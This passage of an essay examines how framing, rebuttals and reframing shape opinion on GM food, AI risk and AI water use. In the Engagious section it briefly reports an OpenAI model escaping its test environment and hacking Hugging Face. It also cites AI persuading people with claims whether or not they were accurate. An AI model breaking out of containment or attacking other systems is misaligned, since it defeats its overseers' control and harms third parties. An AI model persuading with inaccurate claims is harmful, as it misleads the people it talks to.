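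Speaking can still be worthwhile when opposing frames cancel out. Suppose a frame in favour of GM corn raises support by 6 points and a frame against it lowers support by 6. Support doesn't change among people who hear both, but it falls by 6 points among people who hear only the critic. If the critic is going to speak anyway, support ends up 6 points higher when the scientist speaks too.

The weighted sum of beliefs suggests another way a weak reply can fail. In the earlier example, the parent's attitude to GM corn improved from −3.0 to −1.6 when the scientist talked about hunger. The table shows how that attitude might change after a critic replies.

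| What the critic talks about | Attention to allergies | Attention to hunger | Attention to seed companies | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Allergies | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.0 |
| The power of seed companies | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

A critic who returns to allergies wipes out the scientist's gain, as before. But if the critic talks about seed companies instead, the parent ends up disliking GM corn slightly less, because a mild objection has drawn attention away from a serious one.

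In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman again found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought hard about the first message, however, tended to keep the opinion they had formed. So even if the scientist argues as well as her opponent at the meeting, most of her audience may be swayed by whatever they hear in the week before a vote.

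### Do facts make a frame stronger?

Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested this on GM food and carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes of carbon with possible uses in energy and electronics. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), they gave some participants only an argument, for example that nanotubes could make energy cheaper and more plentiful. Others also read a supporting fact, for example that a study suggested nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells. A health warning was sometimes paired with the fact that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes had reacted as they do to asbestos.

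Adding a fact to an argument barely made it more persuasive. Facts also influenced opinions no more than people's values and other background characteristics did. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they judged new facts in a biased way. The first frame people hear about an unfamiliar technology may therefore have an unusual advantage, whether it comes from a company or a campaigner.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on AI persuasion, in which facts worked better than stories or appeals to values. But Druckman and Bolsen added a fact to an argument that already gave people a reason, while the chatbots gave dozens of reasons and could answer each person's objections. A citation may add little to an argument people already find plausible, though a new argument could still change their minds.

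Information can also move people in opposite directions. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, tested whether learning more about nanotechnology would lead everyone to favour it, as Americans who said they already knew about it tended to do. Some of the roughly 1,850 participants received two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks, and the rest received no information.

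On average, the information had no noticeable effect. But the researchers also grouped people by their values, comparing those who favour hierarchy and individual enterprise with those who favour equality and collective responsibility. Without the information, about 61% of each group expected the benefits of nanotechnology to outweigh the risks. With it, the researchers estimated, the figures were 86% for the first group and 23% for the second.

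These readers had received both frames at once, as the audience at the public meeting would. Even when opposing frames cancel out on average, two groups may be moving apart, so researchers should check for this before concluding that a debate had no effect. But the experiment doesn't mean that every balanced explanation will divide people. Nanotechnology did not become a major political dispute in the United States, even though many people have since read about it.

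### Who has tested messages about AI

Most tests of messages about AI come from people who want more regulation. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide from the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that advises campaigners on wording. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would get people to sign petitions or contact politicians. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argues that everyday worries about AI could create public demand for rules against its most severe risks. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

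Two other tests were run outside any campaign. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, examined the common criticism that writing about AI makes machines sound human. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports what its two researchers call a small and scrappy poll, which they ran because they wondered whether the public would dislike the same arguments they did.

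| Test | Participants and dates | What it measured | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 US adults in three survey experiments, July 2022 to March 2023 | Understanding of AI and its biases, and support for policies | To increase support for regulation and turn attention from existential threats to bias and injustice |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people in the US, 20–21 October 2025 | Which messages people found most and least compelling | To create public pressure for rules on AI risks |
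| Engagious | Conservative and liberal men and women, in July and August 2026; it gives no number | Reactions while listening, and discussion | To find a message that wins support for safety rules |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 people in the US, January to May 2026 | Views of AI before and after reading | To find out whether human-like wording changes opinions |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans in four polls, 2024 | Estimates of the chance that advanced AI will wipe out or disempower humanity | To see which arguments for AI risk people find convincing |

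### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each respondent 15 sets of four. Respondents picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, did worst. The researchers concluded that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

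This conclusion is too strong. The method compares messages only with one another, so one of the six themes must come last even if all six would make people more likely to act. Suppose a message about jobs raises support for regulation by 8 points and a message about extinction raises it by 6. If people could sense the difference, they might choose the jobs message every time, and the extinction message would appear ineffective. The survey had no comparison group and no earlier ratings, so it could not measure how much any message changed opinion.

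People may also be poor judges of what persuades them. AI Impacts included a control "argument", which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger from AI.

The results also depend on a few messages. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real; without it, the theme's average was neutral. The jobs theme scored best. People in focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but they rarely connected this with politics because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore score best in this kind of comparison without leading anyone to sign a petition.

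People can give losing control of AI a low ranking and still be concerned about it. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned. People also seem able to worry about dangers that do not affect them personally. In a Clearer Thinking survey, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

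Opinion of AI in general has also changed. Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, cites a Gallup poll in which 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The poll question was not about human survival, but the increase is a reason to be careful with a ranking from October 2025.

By the following summer, Engagious had found a way to make catastrophe sound plausible to both conservatives and liberals. In July its script relied on warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Then details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The August script described this incident instead, and participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.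 Most of them had not heard of the incident before.

Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, and only afterwards discussing future catastrophes and the laws that might prevent them. But it doesn't report trying any other order, so the August groups provide better evidence for using the incident than for the order. The incident's effect is also harder to isolate because the new script made two other changes. It openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising.

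The participants in July supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaigner who wants only these policies therefore might not need to persuade anyone that AI could wipe out humanity.

Both studies suggest that a specific harm persuades people more easily than an abstract one, but that doesn't make it good evidence for every claim that follows it in the script. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can break out of a test environment and attack other systems, while the claim that AI will one day threaten human survival is still a forecast.

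### Human-like language and inevitability

Kendall-Taylor, who runs the FrameWorks Institute, advises against talking about AI as though it were human or unstoppable. He quotes a senator who compared the US Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream. He thinks people who hear this conclude that regulation is hopeless. He says campaigners should not let such ideas "go unanswered", so he is in effect recommending a kind of rebuttal. He wants them to explain that people make AI products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that politicians can regulate the industry as they do others.

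The institute's experiments support parts of this advice. People who read about the human work behind AI agreed less that AI can function without humans than people who read nothing. The drop was about 4% or 6%, depending on the version. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5% with a message that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. A similar message that mentioned bias but not power had an effect of 1.75%, which was not statistically significant.

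These effects are modest, and the questions closely matched what the messages had just told people. FrameWorks Institute also asked about policies such as independent audits of training data, but it reports no effect on support for them. None of its messages presented AI as inevitable and then answered that idea, so the advice about inevitability is based on how people talked in interviews and on the institute's reasoning. The experiments also began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when most people had much less experience of AI.

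The guide also recommends telling people that AI isn't conscious. In interviews and focus groups, this reassured participants who had feared that AI might take over. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it wants them to think about present harms instead. But an AI system would not need to be conscious to do great damage, so these participants may have been reassured for a poor reason.

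The guide also misdescribes how one of its examples of present harm occurs. It says that when insurers use AI to predict which patients need extra care, low past spending gets Black patients labelled high risk and therefore excluded. In the best-known real case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019, the software treated low spending as a sign of good health, so it rated Black patients as lower risk than equally ill white patients and offered them less help. The bias was real, but a campaigner who used the guide's version would give an opponent an easy rebuttal.

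Hou and colleagues tested human-like language more directly. Their participants read seven or eight pages about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). Some read a version that described AI in human terms, such as by saying that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read about the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

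One of these measures is closely relevant to Kendall-Taylor's worry that people who think of AI systems as "agents" with motives will want to punish the machines and forget to regulate the companies. Hou and colleagues described harms involving AI and asked participants to rank the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI system. If Kendall-Taylor is right, the human-like version should have shifted blame from developers to the AI, but it had no substantial effect on the blame given to either.

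This is good evidence that replacing a few verbs in an article will not change what readers think. Hou and colleagues point out that it does not rule out an effect from hearing such language for years. Stating that AI is not conscious is also different from leaving out words like "think", so the institute's definition could still help people even if its advice on vocabulary makes little difference.

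However, a fifth group of 97 people viewed AI's effect on society less positively after reading articles that warned of severe dangers from AI. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though this result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human. Even the warnings did not clearly change people's views on whether humans could lose control of AI.

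### Appeals to experts

In the AI Impacts poll, citing worried experts did worse than any other argument for taking the danger of AI seriously. A reader's comment on the post offers a good explanation. The argument said that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. Before reading any arguments, participants gave a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24% for the broader danger that AI would cause extinction or disempower humanity. Someone who had said 11% and then learned that experts said 5% had a reason to worry less.

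Appeals to experts can also favour a technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. It draws on the gateway belief model, in which people who learn that scientists agree adjust their own beliefs, and then their support for action.

An opponent can attack a message about scientific consensus by producing experts who disagree. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). A message that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised Americans' estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also read a misleading petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed, almost the whole gain disappeared. But when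 the researchers warned people beforehand and explained in detail what was wrong with the petition, about two thirds of the gain remained.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations of how to protect a message from a reply. The method may be harder to apply to AI, because the climate petition was misleading, while experts do disagree about many of AI's future effects, so an honest speaker on either side would have to claim consensus on something narrower.

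### After a reply

Among the tests of AI messages, the AI Impacts poll comes closest to measuring opinion after a reply. Its first round listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk. After reading both, 21 people lowered their estimates of the danger, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

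The first result is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 tries. But the researchers compared separate rounds and did not randomly assign people to read counterarguments. No group read only the counterarguments, so we can't tell whether the arguments for AI risk had no effect or kept people from lowering their estimates further.

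Engagious tested a script for the other side, in which an optimist promised huge gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of the promises and doubted that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. Engagious does not report what people thought about regulation after hearing both scripts. It considered the optimist's arguments weak, and Chong and Druckman's results suggest that a weak opposing frame is a poor test of whether a framing survives a reply. Some conservative men raised a stronger objection themselves, that the United States might restrain its own companies while China did not. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so the objection did not necessarily turn them against regulation.

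People can also argue back themselves, as Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. In 2024, 336 participants rated how much they wanted US defence spending to rise or fall, talked to a chatbot, and then gave a second rating. One chatbot argued for lower spending and another for higher, both appealing to careful use of public money, and a third was neutral.

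Wise and colleagues report that people whose politics clashed with the chatbot's position often hardened their views. They say that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot arguing for cuts and over half of liberals resisted the one arguing for increases. The table compares these people with those who talked to the neutral chatbot.

| Group and chatbot | Moved away from the chatbot's position | Made the same move after the neutral chatbot | Moved towards the chatbot's position | Made the same move after the neutral chatbot |
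|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, chatbot arguing for cuts | 34% | 26% | 23% | 17% |
| Liberals, chatbot arguing for increases | 11% | 13% | 37% | 13% |

Each of the two conservative groups contained 35 people, so the gap between 34% and 26% is three people and could easily be chance. Liberals showed no sign of backfire. Most of the "over half" who resisted gave the same rating as before, and nearly three times as many moved towards the chatbot's position as did after the neutral conversation.

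Wise and colleagues may have missed some backfire, because they left out 178 people who did not finish, including those who sent too few messages. People annoyed by the chatbot may have been among them. But the reported data give little reason to think that an opposing frame hardens people's views. The study was also not about technology, and no participant heard from a second chatbot that took the other side.

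The FrameWorks Institute, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues did not show participants a message and then a reply to it. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read a message about AI, a strong reply, both or neither, and would ask about specific policies immediately and again some weeks later. It would also need to test several themes, because the message that works best without a reply might not work best with one. An opponent could answer a warning about jobs by saying that AI will create new ones, and dismiss a warning about extinction as science fiction. Nobody has tested which of those replies would weaken its warning more. The October 2025 survey tested both warnings without replies, so a campaigner who chooses jobs over extinction because of it can't know whether jobs would still be the better choice once an opponent responds.

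## A worked example: AI and water

The popular claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email has had a detailed public reply. In Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), Andy Masley recalls that when he ran an effective altruism group in Washington, DC, people at parties kept telling him chatbots were terrible for the environment. He began publishing rebuttals in 2025, and they have become the best known on the subject.

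### How the bottle grew

The bottle first appeared in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), but as the water needed for roughly 10 to 50 answers from GPT-3, an early relative of the models behind ChatGPT. Li and colleagues did not measure any water. They estimated how much electricity one answer takes and multiplied it by the water that data centres and power stations evaporate for each unit of electricity:

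0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14) litres per kWh ≈ 0.017 litres

The 0.55 is the water used for cooling at the data centre, and the 3.14 is the water used at the power stations. The 1.17 allows for electricity the data centre uses on things other than computing. The total comes to 17 ml per answer for an average American data centre, or a half-litre bottle for every 30 answers. Only 2.2 ml of the 17 evaporates at the data centre.

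The least certain figure is the 0.004 kWh, which comes from a remark by GPT-3's developers that generating 100 pages took about 0.4 kWh. Li and colleagues suspected it was too low, and cited an estimate of 0.016 kWh for another model of similar size. At the same rates, that would use 68 ml of water, still far short of a bottle.

In September 2024, Pranshu Verma and Shelly Tan of the *Washington Post* illustrated how much water and energy GPT-4 uses to write an email (FlowingData, *Energy used to generate an email with AI*, 2024). Their figure was one bottle of water per email, or 519 ml for 100 words, according to Fortune. Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers behind the 2023 paper, did the calculation. Masley points out in *I might have found the specific way* that the figure was about 30 times Ren's earlier estimate.

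Almost all of the increase came from the electricity. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee hauntsaninja (2025) gives the *Post*'s figure as 0.14 kWh per email, 35 times the 2023 assumption, and suggests checking it against OpenAI's prices. At the time, OpenAI charged at most $10 for a million tokens (pieces of words) from GPT-4o, so a 100-word email cost at most 0.12 cents. At 8 cents per kWh, 0.14 kWh of electricity costs 1.1 cents, so OpenAI would have been spending nine times its price on power alone. The check isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o was newer and cheaper to run than the original GPT-4, but it was a good reason to doubt the figure.

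Ren has since told Sentient, for *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the figure was the best estimate possible at the time but "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". He had taken the electricity estimate from EcoLogits, an organisation that tracks AI's energy use, and EcoLogits now estimates that an email uses about 6 ml of water, a little over a teaspoon. Google reports only 0.26 ml for a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot, but *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that this leaves out the water used by power stations.

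### A thousandfold error

Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI* contained a larger mistake. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), Masley divided the figure in Hao's notes for the residents' water use by the number of residents and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, less than people need to drink. He suspected that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand litres each.

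Hao and a collaborator in Chile found that a government document had "litres" where it should have had "cubic metres". Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December, thanked Masley and took responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. The data centre could have used 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents used 5.10 billion, so the true ratio was 1.045.

She also corrected a sentence saying that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Li and colleagues had projected that AI would withdraw this much, which includes water that power stations take from a river and then return. They expected it to consume only about a tenth as much, mostly by evaporation.

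Masley and Hao still disagree about Cerrillos. The book's figure for the data centre was the most water Google would have been allowed to draw. A Google site in Oregon with the same limit used about a fifth of it, so Masley thinks the Chilean one would have used 0.22 times as much water as the residents, and that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Hao replies that any discount for an unbuilt data centre is speculation, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. The factor of 1,000 was a plain error, but the remaining factor of 4.5 is an estimate based on one site in another climate.

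This rebuttal changed what Hao, who had made the claim, was willing to say. It probably helped that Masley identified a specific mistake and offered an explanation Hao could check. The corrected number is still large for a single building in a country that has had a drought for well over a decade. According to WIRED, Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the local aquifer.

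### The national total

Masley's main rebuttal, *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, starts with water use across the United States. He estimates that data centres consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, including water used to generate their electricity (a US gallon is about 3.8 litres). That was roughly 0.2% of the country's daily consumption of about 132 billion gallons. He attributes about a fifth of the data centres' share to AI.

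Newer publications agree that the share is small but differ on its size. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (July 2026) still uses an estimate for 2023, when data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons, up from 5.6 billion in 2014. The water consumed by the power stations is harder to estimate. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) found estimates ranging from 2.4 to 12 times the data centres' own consumption. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, uses the figure of 12, which comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

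| What the 2023 estimate includes | Million gallons a day | Share of 132 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 47 | 0.04% |
| Data centres and power stations, at 2.4 times | 158 | 0.12% |
| Data centres and power stations, according to Masley | 200–250 | 0.15–0.19% |
| Data centres and power stations, at 12 times | 606 | 0.46% |

Masley's total may therefore be less than half the true one, though even the highest estimate is under half a percent. The Congressional Research Service also says that data centres' direct use is about 2% of national consumption, but that would be 2.6 billion gallons a day, more than 50 times its own figure of 17 billion gallons a year.

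The share will probably grow. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and will use 649 in 2030. If water use also grew 3.4-fold from its 2023 level, data centres and their power stations would account for 0.4% to 1.6% of current national water consumption. This projection is rough because AI servers run hot and can need more cooling water than ordinary ones, while some new cooling systems evaporate no water.

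Masley makes a similar comparison for individuals. The average American uses about 1,600 litres of water a day, counting food, purchases, electricity and use at home. Twenty emails at 6 ml each would add less than 0.01%. At 519 ml each they would add only about 0.65%, so the comparison would make the bottle much less alarming even if that figure were right.

### The local peak

A town can run short of water even if data centres account for a tiny share of national water use. Cooley and Shimabuku collected data on 65 data centres around the world and found that the median one withdrew 121,000 gallons a day and the largest user 3.9 million. These are yearly averages, but data centres need the most water on the hottest days, when other customers need more too.

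*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that averaged 23,000 gallons a day but had a requested peak of 700,000, about 30 times as much. For typical users of a public water system, the peak is 1.5 to 2.5 times the average. A water company has to build its pipes and treatment works for the peak. Han, Li and colleagues argue in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), which Ren also worked on, that many American communities don't have this much spare capacity. A data centre can use dry cooling instead, but that takes more electricity just when the grid is under most strain.

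Masley accepts that data centres need careful planning, but says he has found only one place, Newton County in Georgia, where they seem to have helped raise water costs. The problem behind a well-known *New York Times* headline about taps running dry near a Meta data centre was sediment stirred up by construction, before the data centre opened. In Maricopa County, Arizona, golf courses use about 30 times as much water as all the state's data centres, and Masley calculates that the data centres bring in 50 times as much tax per gallon.

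He also answers the complaint that data centres use drinking water. He argues that treating fresh water is cheap and that a large, reliable customer helps a water company spread its fixed costs. Some technology companies have also paid for local improvements, as Google did for a treatment plant in Council Bluffs, Iowa.

The argument about reliable customers is the weakest of these. A site that needs 30 times its average supply on a hot day may force the water company to build capacity that sits unused for most of the year, and then it matters a great deal who pays for it. Masley's comparisons also need checking, because he now thinks his steel industry figure measured withdrawal rather than consumption, the same confusion he found in Hao's book.

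Molly Taft, who wrote the WIRED article, put Masley's case to researchers. Fengqi You of Cornell University said water was not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but that AI data centres would be a big problem in places already short of water. Jonathan Koomey, who has worked on Berkeley Lab's estimates, thinks people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computing, but said that each proposed site needs its own assessment. He also doubts that data centres' water use should include water used by power stations, since we seldom count it for other industries.

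Taft also describes the industry's secrecy. A city in Oregon spent months in a legal battle with a newspaper to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, calling the figure a trade secret. If residents can't find out a data centre's actual water use, they may have only the maximum in its permit to judge by.

Both sides have made statements that are true but misleading:

| Claim | Assessment |
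|---|---|
| ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email | False for current systems, which use a few millilitres |
| Google's Chilean data centre could use a thousand times as much water as the residents | False; at its permitted maximum, it could have used about 1.05 times as much |
| American data centres used 17 billion gallons of water in 2023 | True, but misleading without the national total, of which it was about 0.04% |
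| Data centres use less water than America's golf courses | True, but misleading as an answer to a town worried about its own supply |
| AI uses more water through power stations than through cooling | True of typical American data centres, though the ratio is uncertain |
| A large data centre can strain a town's water supply on hot days | True where the town has little spare capacity |

The golf comparison has become an industry talking point. Taft found it in an opinion piece by the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, one of whom was campaigning for a data centre in Arizona.

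### Whether the worry was about water

Taft notes that producing one burger takes more than 400 gallons of water and that few people mind. She thinks people who object to AI's water use are really objecting to the idea that AI is worth the water. ITIF is more suspicious and calls water a "convenient hook" for people who oppose data centres in general and want to delay or ban them.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that the complaint about AI's water use appeals to people because nobody is against clean water, the complaint takes no expertise to make, and it lets them feel morally superior to engineers. It concludes that facts will not change their minds and that readers should stop trying to persuade them.

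The essay includes no data on what people believe after reading a rebuttal, and one of its anecdotes counts against its argument. The author has heard acquaintances ask whether ChatGPT really wastes lots of water and say they might stop using it. These people want a factual answer, and it could change what they do. In most experiments on rebuttal, including those on divisive political claims, people move towards the facts. Taft's explanation is more plausible, because someone can accept that an email takes a teaspoon of water and still think AI isn't worth building data centres for, which is a value judgement that the water figure can't refute.

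### An experiment on environmental messages

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, using messages about energy and carbon emissions, not water. The positive message said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with other measures. The negative message said adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A comparison group read no message.

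The table shows how far each message moved the average answer relative to the comparison group, on scales from −100 to 100. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Question | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2* | +5.4 |
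| Do you expect to use chatbots more? | −0.6* | −9.3 |

Both messages changed views of AI's environmental impact far more than support for regulation. The negative message also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, so a false claim about water might damage opinion of AI well beyond its environmental impact. Citing a scientist rather than a journalist made little difference.

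No group read a negative message followed by a correction, and everyone answered straight away. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether correcting the claim about the bottle would undo the negative message's effects, or how long either message's effects last.

### Why trends cannot settle it

Opposition to data centres did not die down after Masley's rebuttals began to spread. More than 230 environmental groups wrote to Congress about the threat from AI and data centres, including the threat to water. By March 2026 the Senate had a bill that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Cooley and Shimabuku say water has been a major driver of local opposition, which has stopped some projects.

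None of this shows that the rebuttals backfired. Companies were planning many more data centres over the same period, often in rural areas, and people were also worried about their electricity bills. Polls taken before and after the rebuttals could not show backfire either, because they would lack a randomly chosen comparison group that hadn't seen Masley's posts.

### Three replies to the bottle claim

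Suppose a company wants to build a data centre outside a small town, and a resident tells the council that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water for every email. The next speaker could answer in any of these ways:

| Reply | What the speaker might say |
|---|---|
| Direct rebuttal | "An email written with ChatGPT takes about a teaspoon of water, including the water used to make the electricity. The bottle comes from a 2024 estimate that assumed far more electricity, and the researcher who made it says it shouldn't be used for today's systems. Each of us gets through about 1,600 litres a day, mostly through food and the things we buy." |
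| Bypass | "AI can also help us use less energy. One study estimates that it could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050." |
| Reframing as a question of siting rules | "What this town has to decide is how much water the building may take on the hottest day of the year. Before we vote, the company should publish that figure, tell us where the water will come from, and agree to pay for any new pipes. We could also refuse to let it use drinking water for cooling." |

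The direct rebuttal should lower belief in the bottle claim, especially among people who had just heard it somewhere. Some people who felt guilty about using a chatbot might stop worrying. The rebuttal should have much less effect on opposition to the data centre, since a resident can accept the teaspoon figure and still ask what happens to the town's water supply in August.

The bypass would probably barely change belief in the bottle claim but make people think better of AI's effect on the environment. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, a similar message did this without clearly changing support for regulation or plans to use chatbots, although nobody there had just heard a false claim about water. An opponent could fairly point out that the 8% is a forecast about managing buildings and has nothing to do with the town's water.

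The reply about siting rules should change what people ask the council for. Residents who had wanted a yes or no might start asking for a limit on peak use, public reporting or a different source of water. There is no reason to expect the reply to change their belief about the bottle or their opinion of AI much, and talk of the hottest day could make some of them more worried about the data centre. But the council can act on these requests, because states and local authorities largely control who gets water. According to the Congressional Research Service, the town of Marana, Arizona, stopped supplying drinking water for cooling data centres in December 2024. A planned data centre campus there has since won rezoning approval, and an irrigation district expects to supply it with non-drinking water. A similar rule might satisfy a resident who is worried about the tap water supply, but not one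 who wants no data centre at all.

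## Is it honest to change the question?

A council speaker who answers the bottle claim by talking about energy savings in buildings may leave residents thinking better of AI but still wrong about its water use. The scientist does much the same if she answers a question about allergies by talking about hunger. Even if changing the subject works, the audience might fairly complain that the speaker misled them, left them ignorant or treated them as fools.

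### A method that works for either side

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, responds to Harford's essay on the weakness of facts. Harford hoped for engaging storytellers who could make people curious about social science. Alexander objects that tobacco companies can hire storytellers too. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company paid for. If both films are good, he expects them to be equally convincing, whatever the truth about smoking.

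Alexander calls methods like this symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Reasoned debate is asymmetric, since under good conditions the side that is right can produce better evidence. People who rely on symmetric weapons win only by luck, about half the time.

Debate is slow and changes few minds, but even a small improvement in individual judgment can make a majority much more likely to be right. Suppose 1,001 people each judge a claim independently. If they have heard only persuasion that works equally well for true and false claims, each has a 50% chance of being right, and so does the majority. If debate raises each person's chance to 55%, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. Real audiences gain less, because people who heard the same misleading speech tend to make the same mistake.

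Bypassing looks like a symmetric weapon. In the weighted sum of beliefs, drawing attention away from an unfavourable belief improves an attitude by the same amount whether that belief is true or false. If a new crop did kill bees, its maker could gain as much by talking about hunger as the scientist does. Tobacco companies did something similar when they sponsored research into other causes of disease. Alexander notes that this research was accurate, but it still drew attention away from cigarettes.

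The tobacco research is also a problem for Alexander's argument, because it misled people with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people with many factual claims whether or not the claims were accurate, which is another problem for the argument. Relying on facts favours the truth only if somebody checks them and notices what is missing.

Alexander would probably accept this, because his minimum standards for a debate allow for checking. The two people must talk to each other, want to be there, and respect each other enough to think they might learn something. They should have no audience cheering them on, and should keep a phone handy to look things up. They must also agree on what they are debating and try to stick to it. He thinks such debates hardly ever happen in politics, and compares them to psychotherapy, in which two people may spend months going over the evidence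 for one belief.

The public meeting fails most of these standards. The parent can check neither the allergy tests nor the benefits for hunger in two minutes, so neither a quick rebuttal nor a reframing is the asymmetric weapon Alexander has in mind. He says people should use rhetoric because their opponents will, as long as they don't mistake it for a long-term solution. The scientist could reasonably do the same and also tell the audience where to find the test results.

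### When a later decision depends on the fact

Bypassing also leaves the mistaken belief uncorrected. In Calabrese and Albarracín's third experiment, for example, most people who read about bees still believed the tumour claim. This may do no harm if the only question is whether they support GM food, but people use the same belief for other decisions.

In the earlier example, the parent put the probability of allergic reactions at 0.4 after the rebuttal but still at 0.8 after the speech about hunger. Suppose the parent later joins a school committee that must decide whether pupils with food allergies can eat the corn, and votes to ban it if reactions seem more likely than not. The vote doesn't depend on the parent's general attitude to GM food, so the parent would keep the corn after hearing the rebuttal but ban it after hearing the speech. A parent who wrongly blames corn for a child's hives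 may also stop looking for the real cause.

The best defence of leaving an error uncorrected is that nobody has time to correct everything, and many errors are harmless. Whether Marmite contains meat, for example, matters to hardly anyone but vegetarians. A speaker can reasonably focus on errors that could affect a decision. However, she often can't tell who in the room will have to make one, so it is worth correcting the error in a sentence, even if she spends the rest of her time on something else.

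### Persuading people or managing them

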